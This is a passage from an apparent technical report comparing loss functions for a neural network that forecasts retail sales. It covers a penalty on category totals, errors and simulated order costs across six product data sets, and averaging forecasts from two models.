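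The penalty on totals did worse at first, raising the average error from 0.583 to 0.655 and helping in none of three comparisons. The later search kept it only for frozen entrées, at a tenth of the original weight, and also chose a smaller training batch for them. Together, the penalty and the smaller batch reduced the error from 0.246 to 0.216 in the search periods and from 0.251 to 0.241 in a period held out of the search. The penalty may have done poorly because it adds up a random batch of items, not the whole catalogue. Part of any gap between forecasts and sales in such a batch is chance, and the network may learn from that noise.

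Evidence for the objection is mixed across the six data sets on which the network used the relative Tweedie loss. The table compares the dollar error in category sales per store and the simulated cost of store orders when each missing unit costs four times as much as an unsold one.

| Data set | Category error, relative loss | Category error, loss on units | Order cost with the relative loss, compared with the loss on units |
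|---|---|---|---|
| Analgesics | 10.7% | 11.0% | +1.2% |
| Bottled juice | 13.9% | 14.0% | −1.7% |
| Cheese | 10.5% | 12.1% | +7.7% |
| Frozen entrées | 20.8% | 18.6% | +2.2% |
| Soft drinks | 20.7% | 21.7% | +7.0% |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 15.3% | 15.0% | +1.5% |

The network trained on relative sales had the lower category error on four of the six data sets, so treating large and small items equally did not generally make these totals less accurate. Unlike a model with one growth factor, a flexible model can fit both large and small items. But the network's store orders cost more on five of the six data sets, by up to 7.7 per cent. On frozen entrées, its category error and order costs were both higher, despite the penalty on totals.

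A retailer can also fit one model to relative sales and another to units, then average their forecasts. In the comparison, the plain average had the lowest error on eight of the nine data sets at the level of whole stores and above, and also on eight of nine for both fast and slow sellers. Averages of different models often do well whatever losses the models were fitted with, so the difference in scaling may not be the reason. On later periods that Iyer and Dabbeeru had kept out of the tuning, the average came first on just three data sets out of eight, though it never came last.
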